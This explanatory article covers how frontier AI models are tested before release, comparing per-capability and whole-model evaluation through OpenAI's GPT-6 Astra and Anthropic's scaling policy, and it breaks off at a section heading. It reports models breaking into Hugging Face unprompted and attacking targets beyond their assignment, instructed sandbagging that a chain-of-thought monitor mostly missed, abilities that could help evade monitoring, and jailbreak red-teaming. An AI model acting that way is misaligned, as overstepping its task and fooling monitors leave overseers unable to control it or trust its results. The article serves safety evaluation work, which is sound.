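# Testing frontier AI models before release, capability by capability or as a whole

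## How frontier models are tested before release

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before releasing one, its developer tests whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or speed up AI research. Governments and independent organisations sometimes run their own tests. This work is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. The term covers testing before public release and, in a wider sense, testing before internal deployment, which is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems.

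Testers can evaluate a model one capability at a time or as a whole. In per-capability evaluation, they measure each dangerous ability against its own threshold and set consequences for crossing it, so a model may need strict safeguards for hacking and none for biology. In per-model evaluation, they make a single judgement that covers the model's risks, behaviour and safeguards. Most developers combine the two methods, and how they combine them affects what the tests miss, how much work they take and how long they delay a release.

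Pre-release testing of frontier models is only a few years old. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists evaluations from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In 2023 METR proposed that developers write down in advance how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies.

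METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve policies that existed in December 2025. All twelve include measures against misuse of a deployed model and some form of accountability, and eleven address protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards. Nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, and a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look safe. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They cover persuasion, self-replication and deception of the developer less consistently.

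### From a training checkpoint to a release

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while it trains, and can begin testing them well before training ends. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies decide which training runs need attention. Some companies test for dangerous capabilities only if a model's training used more than a set amount of computation or was specialised, for instance mostly on biological sequences. During a run, companies can also track the model's perplexity on scientific or technical material, which measures how well it predicts the next piece of a text. A sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models prompts a closer look, as does an unexpectedly low test score, which may come from a broken test or a model that underperforms on purpose.

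Testers next run screening tests, which need few resources and are mostly automated. They commonly compare the new model with an older one that they have already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, they infer that it adds no biological risk and do no further biology testing. They can reach the same conclusion if it scores roughly the same as the older model, provided that it gets the same safeguards. The inference is weaker near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could reflect real progress towards a dangerous ability. Developers may therefore prefer to send too many models on to deeper tests rather than too few.

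One deeper kind of test, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, checks whether a model can help people overcome the obstacles that currently stop them from causing severe harm. For example, if experts think novices fail at biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can supply those skills. If the model overcomes every bottleneck the experts can identify, testers may run a threat simulation, acting out a large part of the harmful scenario from end to end. They might ask biology novices to carry out a safe substitute for the dangerous procedure, some with the model and some without. Because these simulations require so many resources, the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge general risk rather than tying them to a particular release.

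The UK government's testing body works in a similar order. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before taking its present name in February 2025, sets out three tiers of testing as the arrangement it was working towards. A worrying or surprising result in one tier starts the next. The tiers correspond roughly to the stages in the industry report:

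| Depth | Typical content | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Automated benchmarks, comparison with earlier models | Frontier Model Forum: days. AI Security Institute: a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Expert-level tasks, hand-tuned prompts and tools, some attacks by human experts | Frontier Model Forum: a few days to a couple of weeks. AI Security Institute: one to two weeks |
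| Elevated | Extensive expert attacks, trials with human participants | AI Security Institute: several weeks |

The scheme saves effort only if lower-tier tests predict the results of higher-tier ones well. The institute called this an open scientific question and was specifically concerned that a lower tier might produce false negatives, ending an inquiry that should have continued.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes tests by method and purpose. Benchmarks use standard questions or tasks so that testers can compare scores across models and over time. In red-teaming, people (usually experts) act as attackers and look for harmful abilities or weaknesses in the defences. Controlled trials compare what human participants achieve with and without the model.

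A maximal capability evaluation is meant to find the upper limit of what a model can do. Testers usually run it after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds guardrails. A safeguard evaluation comes later, with the guardrails in place. Testers repeat it when the safeguards change, when the model gets more training or a new tool, or when someone builds the model into a larger system. An uplift study uses a controlled trial to estimate how much risk the model adds. For example, one group might work through steps of a laboratory protocol with the model while a control group has only web search. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups.

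Outside testers can join at several of these points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions for them: checking the developer's own work, testing its safety claims by other methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A reviewer might ask, for example, whether a set of hacking exercises measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. To do good work, the AI Security Institute says it needs a version of the model without refusal training alongside the version due for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to train the model further, and regular talks with the people who know the model best. All of this depends on the developer's cooperation. METR could examine DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement because their weights were already public, but it labels its evaluations of GPT and Claude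 models as partnerships. The institute thought that, even with good access, the science was too immature for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe.

If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too. Some of these tests cover one domain, such as checking whether a user can still get help with a pathogen. Others look for a jailbreak, a general technique that defeats every safeguard at once. A few companies set numerical targets for the results. For example, the xAI policy that METR surveyed says the company aims to release a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark.

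*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two stages that developers often conflate: risk analysis, which gathers evidence on how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk is acceptable. Testing is part of the analysis. People with authority then decide whether to accept the risk, and METR's survey shows how much their positions vary between developers. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Executive officers decide at Microsoft, and the chief scientist decides at Cohere.

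A developer can release an approved model in stages, starting with a few trusted users, limiting how much they can ask, or withholding some functions while testing continues. The Frontier Model Forum considers this low-risk where the worry is misuse by people with few resources, since they need wide access to do much harm. Staged release helps far less against a model that acts on its own or a spy who steals the weights. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues more broadly that testing timed to the public launch is inadequate for a model that can do damage while still inside the company. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys can be timed this way because the main danger of those products is to the customer.

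### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, remove its refusals and build software around it that supplies tools and lets it recover from errors. They try to match the effort of a realistic attacker, who might try jailbreaks from an ordinary account or retrain the model after stealing its weights.

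However hard testers try, they cannot prove that they have found the most a model can do. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in METR's survey, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may later do in real use. Users discover better prompts and tools within months of a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for such progress or giving test results an expiry date. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, which happens if testers tune their prompts on the tasks they later score or if the answers have leaked into the training data.

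These tests all measure capability, which is what a model can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write malicious software but almost always refuse, while a less skilled one may often mislead its users. The two measurements also require different versions of the model, because capability testers remove the refusals, which are part of the behaviour that propensity testers want to observe. A full set of capability scores therefore doesn't show how the released version will behave.

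Some company policies do take propensity into account. Google DeepMind lists it among the considerations for a model that reaches its threshold for AI research, and xAI's policy limits a model's dishonesty rate to below 50% on a benchmark called MASK, which is not a demanding standard. A model's behaviour can also make capability tests unreliable if the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which is called sandbagging. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum did not yet see spontaneous sandbagging as a significant risk, though some developers had begun to check for it.

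Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a different failure from July 2026, when OpenAI's models, during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without human direction. A score for hacking skill can indicate that a model is able to do this, but whether it will attack a target outside the test is a question about its behaviour, and such an attack can happen during the test itself.

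### If-then commitments

Per-capability evaluation influences developers mostly through promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. In his main example, X is the ability to give a malicious person advice good enough for a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should not even keep the model. Part of the rule's appeal is political, because people who expect the capability next year and people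 who doubt it will ever come can both agree to a rule that requires little of developers until a model has the capability.

It is hard to find out whether the condition holds. The ideal experiment would give amateurs the model and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can replace the weapon with a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert stand in for a future model over chat to learn where novices most need help, then turn those exchanges into quick automated tests. Most often they give the model questions that are easier than the dangerous task. Failing these is fair evidence that the model cannot do the task, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can. Developers therefore often apply the safeguards early, when a model seems to be nearing the threshold and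 they can no longer rule out that it has crossed it.

That margin also has a drawback, which Karnofsky came to think he had underestimated. By then he worked at Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of its safety policy, so he was defending a change he had pushed for. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes a grey zone in which a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue well enough that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

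Higher thresholds created a worse problem, because declaring that a model had crossed one would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or pause on its own. Karnofsky reports enormous pressure to find that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think it made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also notes that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. Karnofsky still counts one use of such a commitment as a partial success. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak for a limited set of dangerous uses. He thinks the commitment worked in that case because the target was demanding but achievable.

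### Judging each capability or the whole model

Developers can choose when to test a model separately from whether to judge it capability by capability or as a whole. A developer could test one capability every quarter, or the whole model only when its abilities jump. Naver, a South Korean company, plans to evaluate one class of risk, loss of control, every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Anthropic's scaling policy has used both measured progress and elapsed time to trigger new tests.

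One reason to test capabilities separately is that virologists and hackers know different things, and each group can build its own methods and thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives an example of a consideration specific to the cyber domain, where developers also have to weigh how much a model helps defenders. Separate thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels in each of its three risk areas, let everyone know in advance what each result will lead to. They also let a company block answers in one dangerous domain, or send those requests to a weaker model, and release everything else.

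Separate tests are weakest where abilities combine. A model might fall just below the thresholds for hacking and for working unattended, yet still be dangerous because it can hack unattended for days. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that bottleneck assessments do not give a holistic view of risk and usually examine one model in isolation, so they can miss an attacker who uses one model for ideas and another for execution. Experts may also pick the wrong bottleneck. Even within one domain, the AI Security Institute found that performance varied greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind did not predict low scores on the others. A list of dangerous abilities may also leave out how the model behaves.

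The closest the Frontier Model Forum comes to describing a whole-model judgement is a holistic review, often the last stage of a risk assessment. Reviewers follow the developer's reasoning from the test results to the claim that the model is safe, looking for weak steps and unstated assumptions. They need extensive documents, enough time and several exchanges with the developer. The review is hard to standardise because the argument differs from model to model.

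It also relies more on discretion. Microsoft's executives, for instance, must consider whether a model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and two careful people could disagree. Because no single score forces a pause, companies are under less pressure to keep a score below a line, but outsiders also have less to point to if a company releases a model that it should have held back.

### A worked example with invented figures

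Suppose a developer tracks four dangerous capabilities and releases ten models a year. It then has 40 combinations of model and capability to test. If each deep test takes one team three weeks, testing them all takes 120 team-weeks a year.

If the developer screens all 40 pairs first, at two working days each, the screening takes 80 working days, or 16 team-weeks. If it flags eight pairs for a deep test, at three team-weeks each, those take another 24 team-weeks. The total is 40 team-weeks, a third of the original.

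Screening saves time but can miss pairs that need a deep test. If there are eight such pairs a year and screening catches 90% of them, it misses an average of 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 a year, or four in five years. The developer could lower the threshold so that screening flags sixteen pairs, which would probably catch some of the missed cases. The total would rise to 64 team-weeks, still little more than half the 120 needed to test everything. The 0.8 figure covers only misses within the four chosen capabilities. Even deep tests of every pair could miss a danger that arises from two abilities together or from how the model behaves.

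The delay to a release depends on how many teams test at once, so none of these totals gives it. A model that needs all four deep tests requires 12 team-weeks of work. Four teams working in parallel finish in three weeks, while a single team needs twelve. Parallel work requires four sets of specialists and enough computing power at the same time, and Axios reported in July 2026 that the pace of development and soaring compute costs were squeezing the people who do this testing.

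The eight flagged pairs may also be concentrated in a few models. If they all fall on two of the ten, those two models might each need four deep tests before release, while the other eight need only screening. With ten releases a year, a new model arrives about every five weeks, so if a single team spends twelve weeks testing one model, two more will be waiting when it finishes.

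## GPT-6 Astra and separate thresholds for each capability

OpenAI rates its models separately for each capability. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after rating it Critical (the top level) in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI research. The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on risks of severe harm.

The current version of the Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI expected at the time to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but judged Astra by the 2025 definitions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, OpenAI promised to develop the framework further, but it does not appear to have published a new version by the end of October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the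 document that OpenAI revised on 29 October was its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

### How the framework works

OpenAI tracks three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. To qualify for tracking, a capability must offer a plausible route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability. The harm must be something people could not cause with earlier tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion didn't meet these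 criteria, so OpenAI dropped it from the framework in 2025.

OpenAI also studies five "research categories" without setting High or Critical thresholds for them. The categories include working for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, and undermining safeguards.

A model is High in a tracked category if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives someone with basic training real help in making a known weapon. In AI research, a model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

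For hacking, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find zero-days, flaws that nobody has yet discovered, in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

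OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and security controls while it develops the model. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development too. In all three categories, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security standards such a model needs.

OpenAI starts a new round of tests when a planned use of a model could plausibly cross a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. This includes every frontier model intended for outside users, and much more capable agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that only OpenAI's staff will use. Major new features can also start a round, as can small updates that bring an unexpected jump in ability.

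OpenAI first runs each model in scope through a set of screening tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. It sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive, such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. It weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so the scores alone don't determine the rating.

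Once a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. For each way the harm could happen, they list the safeguards, the evidence that these work and the risk that remains. They consider harm by malicious users separately from harm the model causes on its own. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing or proposes stricter conditions.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, can decide without the group, and can accept the remaining risk, although the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

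### From High to Critical in seven months

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The rating was a precaution. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI had said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Its tests for that level included the CVE-Bench benchmark and an internal set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. By the time OpenAI tested Astra, its models did so well on both tests that it retired the tests.

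Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the next level, Critical capability, in Astra. Internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown large gains in coding and hacking, and experts had added their own assessments. The announcement gave no scores and named no tests.

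OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, which included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

Some training had already stopped for another reason. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had not taken part in the break-in. On 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI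 estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

The large run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the new rating on 1 September, reports that some smaller experiments were still on hold. Because OpenAI's response to the break-in overlapped with its response to Astra's test results, it's hard to tell how much of the delay the cyber threshold caused by itself.

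ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's automated tests, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the model had seen some of these flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

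Staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for hacking, and found and used two zero-days during the test. Another internal test used software inspired by components of OpenAI's internal systems, though the company does not rely on the security of that software to contain its models. Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

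The deeper tests came closer to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas or direction. In 29 hours it built a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

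Irregular, an outside security company, also saw a large improvement, but its results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that one of the browser's main protections was switched off during a successful browser attack.

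The published evidence of success against hardened targets therefore comes mainly from one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI could have read the threshold more strictly and kept Astra at High until it had succeeded against more of them. It chose the more cautious rating, which its framework allows when the evidence as a whole supports it.

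### Restricting one category and releasing the rest

The three categories produced different results:

| Category | Astra's level | Main evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Stronger safeguards during development and release, with advanced functions for selected users |
| Biology and chemistry | High | Above the warning score on three of four tests for High and on none of four tests for Critical | Refusals, monitoring and wider access for vetted researchers |
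| AI self-improvement | Below High | Solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, below the warning score | No safeguards required by this category |

OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September. Under the default safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, small attacks that show a flaw is real. It completed 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. In a separate test of advanced hacking tasks, Astra fully answered only 3.5% of requests even for these users. OpenAI planned to open advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first and expand Daybreak Blue afterwards. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described the version available at launch as limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review.

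OpenAI could therefore withhold the functions that led to the Critical rating and still release the model for ordinary work. Judging the model as a whole might also have led to a partial release, but the cyber threshold specified in advance which functions needed the strictest controls.

The arrangement also saved work on the next two models. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it rated High in cybersecurity and biology. It reused the safeguards it had built for the GPT-5.6 versions. Luna did not need the tests for Critical biological capability, because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High.

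Astra itself needed much more work. One measured part of the automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the time spent running the model under attack. Four private red-teaming companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

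The restrictions prompted by Astra's cyber rating could also disrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards could mistake legitimate work for misuse or unauthorised behaviour, including long tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may ask the user to review a flagged action, but in software connected directly to the model, the task stops.

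### Acting before the evidence is complete

To rate a model Critical, testers would normally have to show that it had crossed the threshold. Under "cannot rule out", OpenAI starts treating the model as though it had crossed the threshold unless testers can show otherwise. OpenAI therefore placed Astra under stricter controls 25 days before it was ready to assign the rating. If it had waited for the browser and operating system results, its staff would have continued to train and test Astra under weaker protection during those weeks.

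The drawback is that outsiders learn less from a precautionary rating. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, they could not tell whether the model had the ability or testers had failed to rule it out. Astra's biology rating is ambiguous in the same way, since OpenAI called it precautionary and said that further laboratory studies might change it. Two of the three tests on which Astra passed the warning score may already be too easy for current models, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. This uncertainty resembles the grey zone that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

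OpenAI hasn't said how much doubt triggers its precautions, or how confident it must be to conclude that its safeguards will hold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance.

The gap is widest at the Critical level. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, whose development is supposed to halt until OpenAI has specified the safeguards they need. OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra, continued other work under stricter controls, and then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It may have regarded the controls it introduced in August as the missing standard, but it did not add them to the framework before releasing Astra. Outsiders therefore had no written Critical standard to check the decision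 against.

Precaution also depends on testers noticing signs of danger, which a model could hide by deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it underperforms by choice, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. This casts more doubt on the low ratings than on the Critical one, because successful attacks on a browser and an operating system are direct evidence of ability.

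### When the problem is behaviour

At launch, OpenAI presented Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its main pieces of evidence was a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. Staff took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation the models were running during the break-in, and added a honeypot, a decoy that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned problem. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoy in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

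The UK's AI Security Institute got a different result. On 28 September, after the rollout had begun, it reported that a pre-release version of Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful activity.

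The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI's honeypot imitated a failure that the company already knew about, and a model can pass that test and still overstep its limits in a different setting. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. The institute's percentages may reflect skill as well as tendency, because they count completed attacks. If both models attempted attacks equally often, the one more skilled at hacking would still complete more of them. The figures therefore show that Astra was more dangerous under those conditions, but not necessarily more inclined to attack.

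A cyber threshold could not have captured this as a separate problem, because OpenAI defines High and Critical by what a model can do. Two equally skilled models get the same rating even if one regularly exceeds its instructions and the other never does. Astra's rating also could not have risen, since it was already at the top of the scale. Ratings and behavior were mismatched in the honeypot results too, where GPT-5.6 Sol behaved worse than Astra despite its lower cyber rating.

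The rating did have an indirect effect. Under the framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use. No other tracked category has this requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticises its restriction to cybersecurity. For models rated High or Critical in any category, OpenAI lists a report on such safeguards as a possible response to the risks of long autonomous work. A model with poor judgement and modest skill in all three categories could fall outside both provisions.

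OpenAI had responded in general terms to results of this kind before the institute published its report. It maintains that tests without production safeguards do not reflect normal use, and that several layers of protection help prevent Astra from causing real damage. In addition to the cyber classifiers, a monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end the task. OpenAI accepts that this monitor may miss some misbehaviour or intervene too late.

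That is a reasonable answer for the public version of Astra, which the institute's test did not reproduce. It is less convincing for work inside the company, where testers remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability. OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which implies they were not fully in force during that evaluation. The isolation and monitoring it has since added are also meant to protect Astra's internal use.

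Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. In separate tests for the system card, the AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person up to 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol.

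The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not test whether the model does evade monitors, and it did not have time to finish testing longer tasks. OpenAI found that when staff told Astra to attack the honeypot, a monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack. The same kind of monitor sometimes missed less obvious sabotage.

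OpenAI has since added a behavioural check that applies regardless of a model's capability scores. New Astra models must pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends, before staff can use them. Their use is then restricted for a period before wider internal release. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its coming models required a broader approach than the current framework. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

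## Anthropic's scaling policy and when a new round of tests is due

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied new tests to growth in a model's abilities and to the passage of time, so a round could be due during training or long after release. OpenAI, by contrast, tests every frontier model it plans to offer to outside users. Anthropic has since changed its triggers twice. In October 2024 it introduced a quick check to decide whether a model needed full testing, and in February 2026 it moved its main risk assessment into a report it publishes every three to six months.

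### Growth in effective compute

In 2023 Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but pose no real risk of catastrophe yet. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic promised not to train level 3 models without stronger protection for their weights, or release them without stronger safeguards against misuse.

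To notice when a model was approaching the next level, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even during training, and every three months. The three-month tests were meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and new tools.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Effective compute also accounts for better training methods. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with K times the training compute, its effective compute has grown by a factor of K. Suppose a developer doubles the compute and also finds methods that get 1.5 times as much out of each unit. Effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3, and no test is due. If the new methods instead get 2.5 times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows by a factor of 5 and a new round of tests must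 start.

Developers can't observe the gain from better methods directly, so they have to measure the model's performance and estimate how much extra compute the old methods would have needed to match it. In 2024 Anthropic planned to do this with a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. Any such average can hide a sharp improvement in a single subject.

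Anthropic also wanted its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, so a model that just triggered the warning would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the real threshold. Because Anthropic tested after every 4x increase in effective compute, a model that fell just short of the warning in one round could grow fourfold before the next and still have a margin of about 1.5x. If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

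Anthropic found this hard to carry out. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it hadn't explicitly designed the tests in one domain around the 6x buffer. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. The buffer lapse matters much more than the short delay, because the whole schedule relied on the buffer and Anthropic had no technique for predicting it with confidence. The company also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

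### When small updates add up

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, required full testing for models that were "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. A model met this standard if its effective compute, as measured by automated tests in risky domains, had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment in other cases. Otherwise, Anthropic could rely on the earlier model's results without further testing.

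The choice of baseline matters a great deal here. Imagine that a developer fully tests model A in January and then releases three updates:

| Model | Growth over the previous model | Growth over model A | Full assessment due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, March | 2x | 2x | No |
| C, May | 1.8x | 3.6x | No |
| D, June | 1.5x | 5.4x | Yes |

Under Anthropic's rule, the developer compares each update with model A, so D triggers a full assessment. If it compared each model only with the one before, no step would reach 4x, and a 5.4x increase would go untested. The rule also sets a time limit, so if the developer never built D and kept improving C, a new assessment would be due in July.

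The policy still has gaps. Model C has grown 3.6x and may also have gained four months of better fine-tuning and tools. Neither change triggers an assessment, even if together they make the model much more dangerous. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it could not measure these improvements, but a single breakthrough in fine-tuning might take only a few weeks. The quick check also measured only capability, so it could miss an update that changed how the model behaved.

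Anthropic sometimes did more than the rule required. In August 2025 it released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, less than three months after the original and before the six-month trigger. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* still includes new results on biology, autonomy, hacking and behaviour. The European Union's code of practice has its own rule for when a developer may treat two models as similar.

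### Claude Opus 4 and the problem of ruling out a danger

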